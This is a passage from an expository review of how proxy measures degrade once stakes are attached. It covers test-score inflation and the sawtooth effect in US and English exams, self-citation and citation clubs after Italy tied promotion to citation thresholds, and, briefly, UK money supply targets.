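Data collected before a measure has stakes cannot show whether people will game it. In such data, the centres with the highest employment rates might also raise earnings the most, which would make the employment rate look like an excellent proxy. But in the shared-cost model with a stake of 10, an agent with a gaming skill of 0.8 does 10 units of real work and scores 10, while an agent with a skill of 1.2 does no real work and scores 14.4. Courty and Marschke conclude that the only way to find out whether a measure is good is to try it.

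Courty and Marschke propose a test for gaming in *A General Test of Gaming*. Their hypothesis is that people are gaming a measure if its correlation with the goal falls once the measure comes into force. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (2008), they found evidence of such distortion in a public-sector organisation. Sloof and van Praag, in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, later applied the test to Economic Value Added, a measure of company profit after the cost of capital.

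With this test, researchers don't have to observe the gaming, which people usually hide. They do need a separate estimate of the goal, which may be as expensive as the training experiment was. The test can also give the wrong answer. The correlation can fall because real performance has become more uniform, as it did in baseball, and the correlation can stay the same if everyone games equally.

A single comparison also provides little evidence about the staging claim. If the correlation falls as soon as the measure takes effect, people probably gamed it from the start. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison over several years to find out whether the correlation holds at first and falls later.

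## What happens to test scores when an exam is introduced and replaced?

When a school system replaces an exam, scores often fall in the first year and then climb for several years, until the next replacement brings them down again. Researchers call this the sawtooth effect, after the shape of the graph. The pattern bears on the claim that proxies fail in stages, because each new exam makes some of what teachers knew about the old one useless, and they have to learn the new one.

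### Above average in all 50 states

In the 1980s many American school districts bought standardised tests from commercial publishers. The publishers first gave each test to a national sample of pupils, and districts compared their own pupils' scores with those results, called norms. John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, was surprised that the state's pupils scored above the national average even though they did poorly on other measures. *The Source of Lake Wobegon* (Phelps, 2010) says that Cannell surveyed the other states and reported in 1987 that all of them were above average on elementary school tests. People called this the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town in a radio comedy where "all the children are above average".

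The national average came from an earlier sample, so every state could honestly have beaten it if pupils everywhere had improved since then. Cannell listed outdated norms and teaching to the test among the possible causes, but mainly blamed dishonest educators and lax security.

In 1990 the education researchers Linn, Graue and Sanders studied what happened when states changed tests. *What is the Sawtooth Effect?* (Newton, 2020) describes the classic case, in which a state gives the same test to each year's fifth-graders and their average rank against the national norms rises year after year. The state then switches to another publisher's test of the same subjects. The next fifth-graders rank much lower, and the average rank starts rising again in the years that follow.

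If pupils had learned more maths, most of the gain should have carried over to the new test. But lower scores on the new test do not prove that the old scores were inflated, because the new test may have more recent and therefore harder norms. A better check is to bring back the old test after teachers have stopped preparing pupils for it.

### The old test, four years later

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large, poor urban district whose name they kept secret. The district had switched from one commercial multiple-choice test to another in 1987. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test to 840 third-graders in 36 schools. They reported scores as grade equivalents, in which each tenth of a point is about a month of schooling and 3.7 is the national median for the spring of third grade. The table shows the median school's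 score.

| | 1986 | 1987 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, old test | 4.25 | | 3.83 |
| Maths, new test | | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| Reading, old test | 3.8 | | 3.4 |
| Reading, new test | | 3.0 | 3.1 |

The district's own maths results fell by about half a school year when it introduced the new test, and had fully recovered by 1990. But pupils who took the old test in 1990 scored about four months behind those of 1986.

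The old test's norms were also seven years older and easier. On newer norms the 1990 score of 3.83 becomes 3.7, six months below the score on the new test. A similar adjustment to the 1986 score would remove only a month or two of the drop in 1987. The median school therefore scored 3.7 both on the new test before teachers knew it well and on the old test after they had stopped teaching to it. The exact match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that pupils' maths was about average throughout, and that preparation for whichever test was in use added roughly half a school year to scores.

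The gap varied widely between schools. Five of the 36 scored at least a year lower on the old test than on the new one, and one scored more than three years lower. Some of this variation came from the new test's scale, which spread out high scores. Still, subtracting the same amount from every school's score would not have corrected the results.

Pupils might simply have tried less hard on a test that didn't count. To check this, the researchers gave about 135 pupils a parallel form of the current test, with the same design but different questions, a few weeks after the official one. Scores on the two tests were within a month of schooling of each other. This suggests that pupils tried about as hard on both, although their recent practice could have hidden some loss of effort.

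The two commercial tests may also have covered different material, so the researchers wrote their own test, which matched the content of the current one but used other formats, such as open-ended questions. They adjusted for its difficulty using the scores of pupils in two districts that did not use the current test. Pupils in the district being studied scored seven months lower in maths and three months lower in reading on the new test than on the current one. This is the study's best evidence of score inflation, because neither old norms nor a change of curriculum can explain it.

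Reading scores fell by eight months in 1987 and rose by only one month over the next three years, so they did not follow the simple sawtooth pattern. Harder norms probably explain two or three months of the fall. By 1990 the median school did about equally well on both tests once the norms were comparable. Koretz has argued elsewhere that reading tests offer fewer opportunities for narrow preparation than maths tests do. That would explain why scores didn't recover, but it makes the size of the original fall harder to explain.

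The study gives little evidence of when inflation began, because the researchers gave the old test only once. But the district's maths scores rose fastest between the first and second years of the new test. If most of that rise was inflation, as the 1990 comparison suggests, teachers learned the test quickly.

### Rising grade boundaries in England

In England, pupils take GCSE exams at about 16 and A levels at about 18, with AS levels in between. To avoid penalising the first pupils to sit a new exam, the exam boards set the grade boundaries, the marks needed for each grade, so that a year group with similar earlier results gets similar grades. If the second year's pupils do better on the exam, the boards raise the boundaries and the grades stay about the same. The published results therefore barely show the sawtooth.

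Ofqual's *An investigation into the ‘Sawtooth Effect’ in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) looked for the effect in grade boundaries. Ofqual, which regulates the exams, followed more than 1,100 AS and A-level units after a reform in 2010 and 450 GCSE units after one in 2011. It could observe only the rise after each reform, not the drop when the new exams came in, because the boards had set standards differently before the reforms. On average, the boundaries rose fairly quickly for three years and then more slowly. Ofqual estimated that this was equivalent to results improving by about 2% in each of the first three years and 0.5% a year after that. The boundary for an E at AS and A level was an exception, rising at a steady rate throughout.

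Boundaries can also rise because papers get easier or markers more generous. Ofqual therefore asked examiners in four subjects to rank pupils' scripts from different years by quality, and most of the rankings broadly matched the boundaries. This makes it more likely that the quality of pupils' work changed.

Ofqual concluded that teachers and students take about three years to get used to a new exam, and that later improvements are more likely to be real. But it acknowledged in its summary, *Investigation into the Sawtooth Effect in GCSEs, AS and A levels*, that it could not separate familiarity from real learning. Pupils can produce better scripts by understanding more physics or by knowing what examiners like.

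Newton, who also worked at Ofqual, gives a reason to doubt that later gains are more trustworthy. He divides the rise in scores into two overlapping parts. "Recovery" happens as teachers get better at teaching the new content and pupils get used to the new format. It starts immediately and then fades. "Augmentation" happens as teachers discover which questions tend to come up and find shortcuts for answering them. It starts later because teachers need several years of past papers to do this.

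This is the staging claim applied to exams. Newton presents the timing as likely rather than proven, and says little is known about how long each part lasts. If the claim is right, a rise in scores in an exam's fifth year should worry a regulator more than a rise in its second. Yet Ofqual's *Maintaining standards in summer 2019* treated the end of the transition to another set of new exams as the point when boards could start recognising genuine changes in performance.

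The longer history of GCSEs is inconclusive. In English, the share of entries graded C or above rose from 44% in 1988, the first year of the exams, to 58% in 1994. In maths, it rose from 37% in 1988 to 47% in 1993. The rise then slowed a little but continued until the authorities acted against grade inflation in the 2010s. Newton lists many possible causes unrelated to a new exam, including lenient grading, better teaching and the internet, and warns that the mix of pupils also changed.

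### Test weights and inference weights

Scores can rise faster than learning because an exam covers only part of a subject. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, Koretz (2015) quotes a warning about this from 1951, long before Goodhart and Campbell stated their laws. E. F. Lindquist, a pioneer of standardised testing, predicted that a widely used test would become "the real objective of instruction" and that its scores would become less correlated with the wider goal.

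Koretz breaks a test down into elements, meaning anything that affects how pupils perform on it. An element's *test weight* is how much the score depends on it. Its *inference weight* is how much it matters to the conclusion people want to draw, such as how good a pupil is at maths. An important topic that the test leaves out has a high inference weight but a test weight of zero. The layout of a question may have a considerable test weight, even though it is irrelevant to that conclusion.

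Suppose that algebra and statistics are equally important, but algebra earns 80% of the marks in an exam. Pupils know 60% of each topic, so both their score and their true attainment are 60. Their teacher then moves lessons from statistics to algebra, and they end up knowing 75% of the algebra and 45% of the statistics:

score = 0.8 × 75 + 0.2 × 45 = 69

attainment = 0.5 × 75 + 0.5 × 45 = 60

The score has risen by nine points, but attainment has not changed. Koretz calls this shift in teaching time *reallocation*. Each part of the exam is still accurate, since the pupils do know more algebra. The error comes from treating algebra as representative of the whole subject.

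*Coaching* concentrates on incidental features of the test. If a trick raises the pupils' algebra marks from 75 to 85 without teaching them any more algebra, the score becomes 77, and the exam now overstates their knowledge of algebra as well. Koretz's example is Pythagoras' theorem, which relates the three sides of a right-angled triangle. Exam questions often use triangles with whole-number sides, such as 3, 4 and 5. A test-preparation book for Massachusetts advised pupils to memorise the common combinations, which lets them answer without understanding the theorem.

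Newton adds *realignment*, which happens when the syllabus changes. If statistics replaces calculus, teachers ought to teach statistics, and they will probably teach it better in the third year than in the first. The pupils' gains are real, but they don't show that maths teaching as a whole has improved, because the teachers started from an unusually low base. Newton also distinguishes *adeptness*, pupils' growing ability to handle a new format and show what they know.

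### From honest teaching to cheating

Realignment is honest teaching, and adeptness mostly is too, because an unfamiliar format can make pupils look weaker than they are. A new exam may therefore give scores that are too low at first, even without gaming. This early failure fits the staging claim, though people usually worry about scores that are too high.

Reallocation is honest when a teacher drops a trivial topic to spend longer on an important one, but it is gaming when the teacher drops an important topic because it never comes up in the exam. Coaching is nearly always gaming, except where it helps pupils with a format so unfamiliar that it would otherwise hide what they know. Cheating, such as changing pupils' answers or showing them the questions in advance, is always gaming.

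The boundary between practice and coaching can be hard to see in a classroom. Shepard, one of Koretz's co-authors in 1991, gives an example in *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing* (2003). A test asked third-graders to circle one-third of three ice cream cones, and the district's practice materials asked them to circle one-third of three umbrellas. Many pupils who have practised only this way cannot circle two-thirds of nine sticks. Shepard also describes an experiment in which students learned to convert either Roman numerals to Arabic or Arabic numerals to Roman. Those tested in the opposite direction from their training scored 35 to 50 percentile points lower.

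The 1991 study and Ofqual's both measured the total change in performance, not the contribution of each practice, so neither shows the order in which these practices appear. Realignment may plausibly come first, then reallocation, then coaching, because each needs more knowledge of the exam than the last.

Some score inflation may appear in a test's first year. Teachers can use coaching that works on almost any test from the start, such as teaching pupils to eliminate wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. Gains from this coaching carry over when one multiple-choice test replaces another, so the drop in the sawtooth may understate how inflated the old scores were. Cheating can also start immediately, because it requires access to the questions rather than years of experience.

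Test scores can become inflated quickly. Koretz reports that within two years of a new testing programme in Kentucky, fourth-grade reading scores rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation, but scores on a national test of similar content did not rise. Any period in which the Kentucky scores accurately reflected students' reading ability was therefore short.

### Learning what comes up

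Research on how predictable exams are provides the best evidence that experience matters. Koretz describes a study he did with Holcombe and Jennings of maths tests in New York and Massachusetts between 2006 and 2008. Over the three years, New York's eighth-grade test covered only 58% of the state's standards, the official list of what pupils should know, while the Massachusetts test for the same grade covered 90%. One New York standard, on angles and parallel lines, came up six times in four years, and another, on representing numerical information in different ways, never came up.

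The questions on a given standard could also be very similar. New York pupils were supposed to apply percentages to taxes, discounts, interest and so on. Over five years, 11 of the 12 questions gave a starting amount and a percentage and asked for either the product or the new total, while the other asked for a percentage change. Another standard required pupils to compare numbers in scientific notation, such as 3.2 × 10⁵. Four of the five questions on it showed four numbers and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the largest exponent and, in a tie, the one with the largest number in front, and pupils could follow this rule without knowing what either figure meant.

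Jennings and Bearak found in 2014 that pupils improved more on questions about standards that had carried a lot of marks in previous years, as one would expect if teachers learn from past papers. The same pattern could also appear if those standards were the most important ones, but Koretz notes that states often seem to have set the weights without deciding what was important.

Teachers in England also study past papers to predict questions. Newton summarises an Ofqual study by Holmes and colleagues (2020), who gave teachers of history, politics and psychology the previous four years' exam materials and asked them what would come up next. The teachers often looked for topics that came up in rotation or had not appeared recently, which they could not have done with a new exam. But they also relied on how central a topic was to the syllabus, which they could have judged from the start. Question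 spotting can therefore begin early and improve with experience, so there is no clear boundary between an honest period and a gamed one.

Exam designers have reasons to keep questions predictable. It is cheaper to adapt an old question than to invent a new one, and parents and teachers protest when an exam surprises them. Similar questions also make it easier to compare one year with another. But Koretz points out that such comparisons may be precise and still badly misleading if scores are inflated.

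### Are stakes or lax security to blame?

Phelps, like Cannell, blames score inflation on lax security rather than high stakes. Districts in the 1980s often ran the commercial tests themselves and could reuse the same questions for years, let teachers see them in advance and give pupils extra time. In South Carolina, for example, teachers could look at the commercial test booklets before test day, but not at those for the state's graduation exam. Phelps points out that Cannell documented inflated scores on tests like the commercial one, and that all but one of the tests in Cannell's data had no official consequences for pupils or schools.

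Phelps then compared states using Cannell's data. After adjusting for each state's performance on a national test, he found that scores on the commercial tests were 11.4 points above the national median in states that also had a high-stakes test and 8.2 points above it in states that did not. The difference was not statistically significant. In a regression on 20 states that also accounted for security, changes of questions and general achievement, states with a high-stakes test instead had about 6.5 points less inflation, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

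Phelps's regression is weak evidence against the claim that high stakes inflate scores. The scores Phelps examined usually came from a different test than the high-stakes one, so the regression cannot show whether stakes inflate scores on the test that carries them. It also doesn't support Phelps's own explanation, because neither test security nor changing the questions had a detectable effect. Phelps accepts that it is a poor test of the security hypothesis, since states with several tests could choose which one to describe in Cannell's survey.

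The strongest predictor of score inflation in the regression was low general achievement, which Phelps takes as a sign that administrators in weak states inflated scores to compensate. But Phelps calculated inflation by subtracting a state's advantage on the national test from its commercial test score. A poor national result therefore raises a state's inflation figure, which accounts for some of the relationship between low achievement and inflation.

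Phelps also criticises the 1991 study. It never identified the district or the tests, so nobody can repeat it, and it presented its findings as preliminary. It said only that people in the district perceived the test as high-stakes. Phelps asks why anyone should expect the same scores on two tests with different content, given four years apart, when only one of them counted.

The secrecy is a weakness. The objection about content applies to the comparison with the old test, but much less to the test the researchers wrote to match the current one. Results on that matching test are also evidence against lax security as the main cause in this district. If teachers had leaked the questions or given pupils extra time, scores should have dropped when the researchers gave different questions themselves, but they barely changed. Phelps finds this result suspicious because pupils ought to try harder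 when a test matters. But the pressure in this district may have fallen mainly on teachers.

Phelps and Koretz disagree partly about what "high stakes" means. Phelps reserves the term for consequences set out in law or regulations, such as a pupil failing to graduate. Koretz accepts that teachers in the 1991 district faced no such formal sanctions, but argues that stakes are high if teachers feel strong pressure to raise scores. Phelps agrees that administrators inflated scores to avoid embarrassment or to advertise their own success. On a broader definition, these motives count as stakes, and lax security made it easy to act on them.

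Phelps also argues that coaching barely works. A review of 21 studies of preparation for the SAT, an American college admission test, found gains of only 0.09 standard deviations in the verbal section and 0.16 in maths. These small gains are a good reason to distrust advertising for short courses, but they are weaker evidence about schools, where teachers can reallocate a whole year of lessons. Koretz considers reallocation the main cause of the sawtooth.

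### Do the gains level off?

If scores rise because teachers are getting used to a test, they should eventually stop rising, since teachers can only become so familiar with it. Linn claimed in 2000 that scores usually do level off. A UCLA document gives Linn's example of Florida, where the state introduced a high-stakes test in the late 1970s and scores rose rapidly, then stagnated.

*State Test Score Trends Through 2007-08, Part 2* (Chudowsky and Chudowsky, 2009) examined whether scores plateau, using 55 sets of results from 16 states, each covering six to ten years of the same test. Only 15 reached a plateau, while 21 rose steadily and 19 zigzagged upwards, according to *Study Disputes ‘Plateau Effect’ in Test Scores* (Sawchuk, 2009). The largest gains did not consistently come in the early years. In a third of the cases they came in 2003–04, when testing under No Child Left Behind, a federal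 law that penalised schools for low scores, was fully in place.

These results count against a sawtooth in which every test follows the same curve. Jack Jennings, whose organisation published the study, suggested that earlier researchers had found plateaus because states in the 1980s and 1990s often reused questions, which made it easier to prepare pupils. Six to ten years may also be too short for a plateau to appear. Chudowsky and Chudowsky found that gains levelled off after nine or ten years in the three states with longer records, though they considered this too little evidence to establish a pattern.

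The results are weaker evidence against the staging claim, which does not require scores to stop rising. Steady gains could mean that schools kept improving or that teachers kept finding new ways to prepare pupils for the test. Bruce Fuller, an education researcher at Berkeley, favoured the second explanation because national tests generally had not shown similar gains. He suspected that scores rose mainly in states that rarely changed their exams. The study could not check this because it included only states that had kept the same test.

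## What happened to citation counts once careers depended on them?

Researchers end each paper with a list of the earlier work they drew on, and each entry is a citation. Universities and governments count citations as a proxy for contributions to knowledge. Unlike students, who don't mark their own exams, scientists write the citations that decide their own and one another's careers.

The simplest measure is the total number of citations a scientist has received. The *journal impact factor* rates journals. It takes the citations a journal receives in one year to items it published in the previous two years, and divides them by the number of articles it published in those two years. If a journal published a total of 200 articles in 2024 and 2025, and its items from those years received 600 citations in 2026, its impact factor for 2026 is 3. People often judge a single paper by its journal's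 impact factor, although a few heavily cited papers can account for most of the citations.

The physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the *h-index* in 2005 as the largest number h such that h of a scientist's papers have at least h citations each. A scientist whose ten papers have 30, 22, 15, 11, 9, 8, 7, 7, 6 and 3 citations has an h-index of 7, because eight papers have at least seven citations but only six have at least eight. If the scientist's next article cites the two papers that have seven citations, the h-index rises to 8. These two self-citations increase the scientist's total of 118 citations by less than 2% but the h-index by 14%.

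### How well citations tracked peer judgement

Citations are a noisy measure even when nobody games them. *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior* (Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli, 2021) quotes a 2008 review by Bornmann and Daniel, which found that scientists cite for reasons other than acknowledging an influence, but concluded that these motives do not vary enough to make citations an unreliable measure of impact.

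Koltun and Hafner (2021), in *The h-index is no longer an effective correlate of scientific reputation*, compared the h-index with the judgement of other scientists, as reflected in major awards. They ranked 1,000 highly cited researchers in each of four fields, year by year, by h-index and by number of awards. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with a statistic called Kendall's tau. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.34 means that the rankings put 67% of pairs of scientists in the same order. A tau of zero means that they agree no more often than chance.

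In physics, the correlation (tau) stayed between 0.33 and 0.36 from 1990 to 2010. The h-index did not exist for the first fifteen of those years, so nobody could have tried to raise their h-index then. The correlation is modest, but restriction of range probably lowered it, because everyone in the sample was highly cited.

### Italy ties promotion to citations

Several countries began to assess research with quantitative indicators in the late 1980s. Italy went further and made them a condition of promotion. Critics had long accused Italian universities of rigging appointments to favour insiders, so Law 240 of 2010 required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to obtain a national habilitation first. A decree of June 2012 set out the criteria.

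In the sciences, candidates normally had to pass thresholds on two of three indicators: articles, citations and the h-index. The first thresholds were the medians for people who already held the rank, so an aspiring full professor had to outscore half of existing full professors on two indicators. Self-citations counted towards the total. In law, economics and most of the humanities, citations played no part.

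Seeber, Cattaneo and colleagues, in *Using citation metrics as part of academic recruitment decisions*, followed 886 Italian scientists in four fields from 2002 to 2014. Citations counted towards habilitation in genetics, psychiatry and managerial engineering, but not in applied economics. In managerial engineering, self-citations per article rose between 2011 and 2014 by 179% among assistant professors, 91% among associate professors and 43% among full professors, who had no further promotion to seek. The 179% was a rise from about half a self-citation per article to 1.3. Assistant professors of psychiatry added more self-citations per article (1.88), but they started from a higher base, so their increase was 73%.

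Scientists with fewer citations, who had more to gain, increased their self-citations more. Seeber and colleagues found no significant increase in applied economics. This comparison is the study's best feature, because a general change in Italian academic life should have affected economists too, but it relies on only one field.

Abramo and colleagues object that three fields out of 109 with citation thresholds are too few to support a general conclusion. Their own study covers 15,037 professors, all in fields with thresholds. Self-citations per paper rose from 1.74 in 2008–2012 to 2.00 in 2013–2017. Part of this rise is expected, because people accumulate more papers of their own to cite. After adjusting for this, and for co-authors, specialisation and other factors, they estimate that the rate rose by 9.5%, or about one extra self-citation for every six papers. When they let the rate vary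 from year to year, it jumped in 2013, probably the first year that papers written in response to the decree could appear.

Self-citation rates rose by 15% among assistant and associate professors who had not obtained habilitation in the 2012 round, but by only 3.3% among associate professors who had. Abramo and colleagues take this as a sign that people responded to their incentives. However, passing in 2012 depended partly on citations, and those who passed had been citing themselves more than those who did not. The gap between the two groups would probably have narrowed anyway, as unusually high and low rates drifted back towards the average. Incentives also don't easily explain why full professors, who could gain only a seat on an assessment committee, increased their rate by 9.9%, while assistant professors who had passed and might want a second promotion increased theirs by 4.2%.

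About 41% of professors did not increase their self-citation, and only 22 out of 14,259 showed an extreme rise. Abramo and colleagues could not tell whether the others were padding their reference lists or crediting their own relevant work more carefully. The difference matters for judging who behaved badly, but it matters less for judging whether the measure changed, since even a deserved self-citation is a response to the measure if a scientist adds it only because it now counts.

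### Citations within the country

Two scientists who agree to cite each other can raise their counts without citing themselves. Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for such "citation clubs" by measuring each country's *inwardness*:

inwardness = (citations from within the country / all citations to the country's papers) × 100

Italy's inwardness rose from 20.62% for papers published in 2000 to 30.73% for those published in 2016. It rose by 1.8 percentage points up to 2008, close to the average of 1.2 for the eleven G10 countries. From 2008 to 2016 it rose by 8.3 points, compared with an average of 4.0, and Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

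Inwardness can rise without gaming. Baccini and colleagues count a citation as domestic if the citing and cited papers share any country. If Italian and French scientists write a paper together, a later citation from a purely French team counts as domestic for Italy. More international collaboration would therefore raise inwardness, but Italy collaborated less than other European countries in the group and showed no unusual increase. Italian scientists might also have moved into narrower specialisms, though it is hard to see why they would have done so in most fields at once.

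Abramo and colleagues point out that the study includes fields in which citations did not count towards habilitation. Economics is one of the 23 fields in which Italy's inwardness rose the most, yet Italian economists faced no citation threshold. Engineers and others who did face a threshold may publish in economics journals, and separate national assessments of research also used citations. Even so, the thresholds probably cannot explain the whole rise.

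In *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, Baccini and Petrovich (2023) acknowledge a flaw in the earlier study's measurement. It counted all citations up to 2016, so papers from 2000 had 17 years to collect them and papers from 2016 had only one. Self-citations tend to arrive sooner than other citations, which inflated the figures for recent years in every country. Baccini and Petrovich therefore counted only citations from the year of publication and the year after. By this measure, domestic citation rates fell in most of the 50 countries they studied, but Italy still diverged from the rest of the G10.

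The correction makes the timing harder to explain. Italy's divergence began in 2010, before the decree. Baccini and colleagues had argued that gaming would appear to start early, because people who pad their references in 2012 cite papers from previous years. But the shorter window counts citations to 2010 papers only if they were made in 2010 or 2011, so padding in 2012 can't explain the divergence in 2010. Scientists may have reacted to the law before they knew the thresholds, or to a national research assessment that began in 2011. Or something else may already have been leading Italian scientists to cite one another more.

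D'Antuono and Ciavarella (2019), in *The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations*, reply that the problem hardly affects leading scientists. They used a ranking of about 100,000 highly cited scientists worldwide and found that the typical Italian in it cited themselves about as much as the typical German, French or Japanese scientist. But 2.08% of the Italians got at least half of their citations in 2017 from themselves, compared with 0.56% in Japan, 0.50% in Germany and 0.21% in the United States. Most of these Italians were near the bottom of the Italian list. Leading scientists could pass the thresholds easily and had little reason to game them, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how other scientists behaved.

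The reform may still have achieved some of its aims. Abramo and D'Angelo found in 2020 that far fewer unproductive scholars were being promoted to professor. D'Antuono and Ciavarella compared the ranking's 2017 list with one based on whole careers, and they credit the reform with an 11.5% increase in the number of Italians in the ranking. This is weaker evidence, because citation clubs could also have produced the increase.

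### Why the h-index stopped tracking awards

Italy's extra self-citations could explain only a small part of the information the h-index lost in physics. Koltun and Hafner found that the correlation between h-index and awards fell from 0.34 in 2010 to 0.00 in 2019. Meanwhile, the average number of co-authors per paper among the highly cited physicists in their sample rose from 121 in 2004 to 952 in 2019.

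Large physics collaborations list all their members on every paper, and the h-index gives each of them full credit. Every member can therefore acquire a very high h-index, including people other physicists would not single out for an award. The Large Hadron Collider, whose experiments have thousands of members, began its main research programme in 2010, which probably explains much of the timing.

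Koltun and Hafner tested this explanation with *h-frac*, which divides each paper's citations by its number of authors before calculating h. Suppose one physicist has 40 papers, each with three authors and 120 citations, and another has 100 papers, each with 1,000 authors and 200 citations. The first physicist has an h of 40 and an h-frac of 40. The second has an h of 100 but an h-frac of 0, because each paper counts for only 0.2 citations after the division.

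| | h-index | Citations per author on each paper | h-frac |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-team physicist | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Large-collaboration physicist | 100 | 0.2 | 0 |

Across all four fields and two citation databases, the average correlation between the h-index and awards fell from 0.27 in 1989 to 0.16 in 2019, while the correlation for h-frac rose slightly, from 0.28 to 0.32. The h-index also became worse at predicting awards five years ahead, but h-frac predicted them about as well as before.

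Very large collaborations explain only part of the decline. When Koltun and Hafner removed everyone who averaged more than 100 co-authors per paper, the h-index's correlation with scientific awards still declined strongly. They conclude that the researchers they removed are an extreme case of a wider change in how scientists publish.

Koltun and Hafner did not examine self-citation, but their results suggest that it was not the main reason the h-index deteriorated. Self-citations also inflate h-frac, so if they had been the main cause, h-frac should have deteriorated too. The results cannot rule out that scientists gamed the h-index by giving authorship to colleagues who had contributed little, because h-frac divides credit among coauthors and would correct for this just as it corrects for honest teamwork. Abramo and colleagues report that they looked for such "gift authorship" in an earlier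 study of Italy's national research assessment, which seemed to reward it, and found no evidence of it.

The decline in physics may also be steeper in this sample than among physicists generally, because Koltun and Hafner chose people who had many citations by 2020, which favours members of large collaborations. But h-frac stayed stable in the same sample, which is hard to explain unless changes in authorship caused much of the decline. Most of the loss therefore looks like the result of changed circumstances, though an unknown part of it may be gaming.

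### Coerced citations, citation rings and paper mills

*Quantitative research assessment* (Ioannidis and Maniadis, 2023) reviews gaming through authorship, citations, editorial positions and journals, as well as outright fabrication. Many of these methods require an accomplice or a victim. A reviewer can press an author to cite the reviewer's own papers, and the author may comply to get published. Journals can raise their impact factors by citing each other, a practice known as "citation stacking". *Paper mills* sell ready-made papers to people who need publications, and these papers can also include citations made to order.

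These methods are hard to date. Abramo and colleagues cite a 2008 description of collusion and a 2015 study of possible coercion by reviewers, but both practices could be much older. A coerced citation looks like any other, and researchers who check only self-citation rates will miss a citation club.

The dates of the incentives are clearer. Baccini and Petrovich found unusual trends in domestic citation in 12 of the 50 countries they studied and then traced each country's research policies. The table gives five examples.

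| Country | Incentive | Reported response |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Payments based partly on citations, from 2002 | Many retracted papers and a black market in scholarship |
| Malaysia | Target in 2007 for the share of staff with at least 100 citations | Rising domestic citation in the following years |
| Romania | Payments for articles from 2007; promotion based partly on citations from 2011 | Journal self-citation and citation stacking |
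| Russia | Drive from 2012 to publish more and raise universities' rankings | Self-citation in conference papers, plagiarism and paper mills |
| Indonesia | National index of papers, citations and h-index, from 2017 | Some top scorers cited themselves excessively or formed citation networks |

All 12 countries rewarded publications or citations in some way. Belgium, Croatia and Sweden also used citations to evaluate universities, but showed no unusual trend. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that incentives distort citation most when they directly affect a researcher's pay or promotion. Their explanation is plausible and fits the Italian evidence, but they looked for policies that could explain the trends after they knew which countries were unusual, and they did not examine the other countries' policies in the same detail. They accept that they have not proved causation.

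The table doesn't show a steady progression from simple tricks to elaborate ones either, since Indonesian researchers used self-citation and citation networks at the same time. Paper mills may have come later than self-citation, because a business needs enough customers to be worth running, but the reports do not establish this.

### Attempts to repair the measures

Seeber and colleagues recommend leaving self-citations out of the count, as do D'Antuono and Ciavarella. Abramo and colleagues disagree. By their figures, this would discard about ten self-citations that used to be considered legitimate for every extra one that appeared after the reform. It would also penalise specialists, who have good reason to build on their own work. Abramo and colleagues would rather have editors and reviewers remove the excess. But reviewers may themselves be demanding unnecessary citations, and excluding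 self-citations does nothing about citation clubs.

Self-citation is also easy to misidentify. The ranking that D'Antuono and Ciavarella used gives scores with and without self-citations, but it counts a citation as a self-citation if the two papers share any author. For one Italian researcher, this produced a self-citation rate of 92%. Abramo and colleagues checked by hand and found that the researcher's own rate was below 25%. Most of the rest came from a prolific co-author who often cited their joint papers.

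Companies that run citation indexes can also penalise journals. Clarivate, which publishes the impact factor, can withhold it from a journal whose citations look manipulated, and Scopus, a rival index, removes some journals. These penalties come after the citations have already counted towards someone's promotion. Since 2015, Ukrainian researchers have needed articles in indexed journals for promotion, and Baccini and Petrovich cite reports that they have published in journals that Scopus delisted.

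The data in the Italian and international studies end by 2019, before language models could write a convincing paper, so they can't be used to measure how AI-written papers have affected citation counts. Generating papers with little effort would make it easier to run a paper mill or supply citations to order, but measuring how far this has happened would require more recent data.

### What changed before the stakes and what changed after

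Citation counts gave every author full credit for a joint paper even before the h-index existed. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price objected to this in 1981 and argued for dividing the credit. The physicists in Koltun and Hafner's study already averaged 78 co-authors per paper in 1994. The flaw became serious as collaborations grew, and it later undermined the h-index in physics.

Self-citation in Italy jumped almost immediately after careers came to depend on citation counts. This fits badly with the staging claim if that claim means people need years under a measure to learn how to game it. Scientists already knew how to cite themselves and only had to learn that it now helped their careers. A broader version of the claim, that citation counts were fairly free of gaming before careers depended on them, is easier to defend. But citations had helped scientists' reputations long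 before 2010, and some of the earlier self-citation may have been strategic too.

Nobody has dated the start of coercive citation and citation clubs well enough to tell whether they began before or after careers depended on citation counts. It is also uncertain when Italian researchers began citing more work from Italy, because the shift seems to precede the detailed evaluation rules.

Italy may soon provide a test in the opposite direction. *Come cambia il reclutamento dei Professori universitari* (imgpress, 2026) reports that a reform of university hiring became law in July 2026. The reform abolishes the national habilitation and gives universities more power over appointments, according to *Riforma concorsi universitari, addio ASN* (Posci, 2026). If the thresholds caused the extra self-citation, it should now decline, especially among scientists seeking promotion. If it persists, scientists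 may be continuing out of habit, or universities may still be rewarding citations when they hire.

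## What happened to UK money supply measures when they became targets?

The UK's money supply figures added up the cash and bank balances of millions of people and companies. Unlike teachers and scientists, who can gain from a high score, almost none of these people and companies cared about the total. The government did, because it hoped to reduce inflation by slowing the growth of money. Goodhart's law came from the early part of this history.

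### What the figures counted

The narrow measure of money, *M1*, counted the public's notes and coins plus sterling bank deposits that people could withdraw on demand. The broad measure, *M3*, also included savings accounts, large fixed-term deposits and deposits in foreign currencies. *Sterling M3*, or £M3, left out the foreign currency deposits.

*Velocity* is national income divided by the stock of money. If national income is £200 billion a year and the money stock is £50 billion, velocity is 4. It follows that:

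growth of national income ≈ growth of money + growth of velocity

National income here is measured at current prices, so it rises with both output and inflation. Suppose velocity stays at 4 and money grows by 8%. National income also grows by 8%, and if output grows by 3%, the other 5% is inflation. If velocity is stable, or at least predictable, a government can aim for a given growth rate of national income by choosing how fast money should grow.

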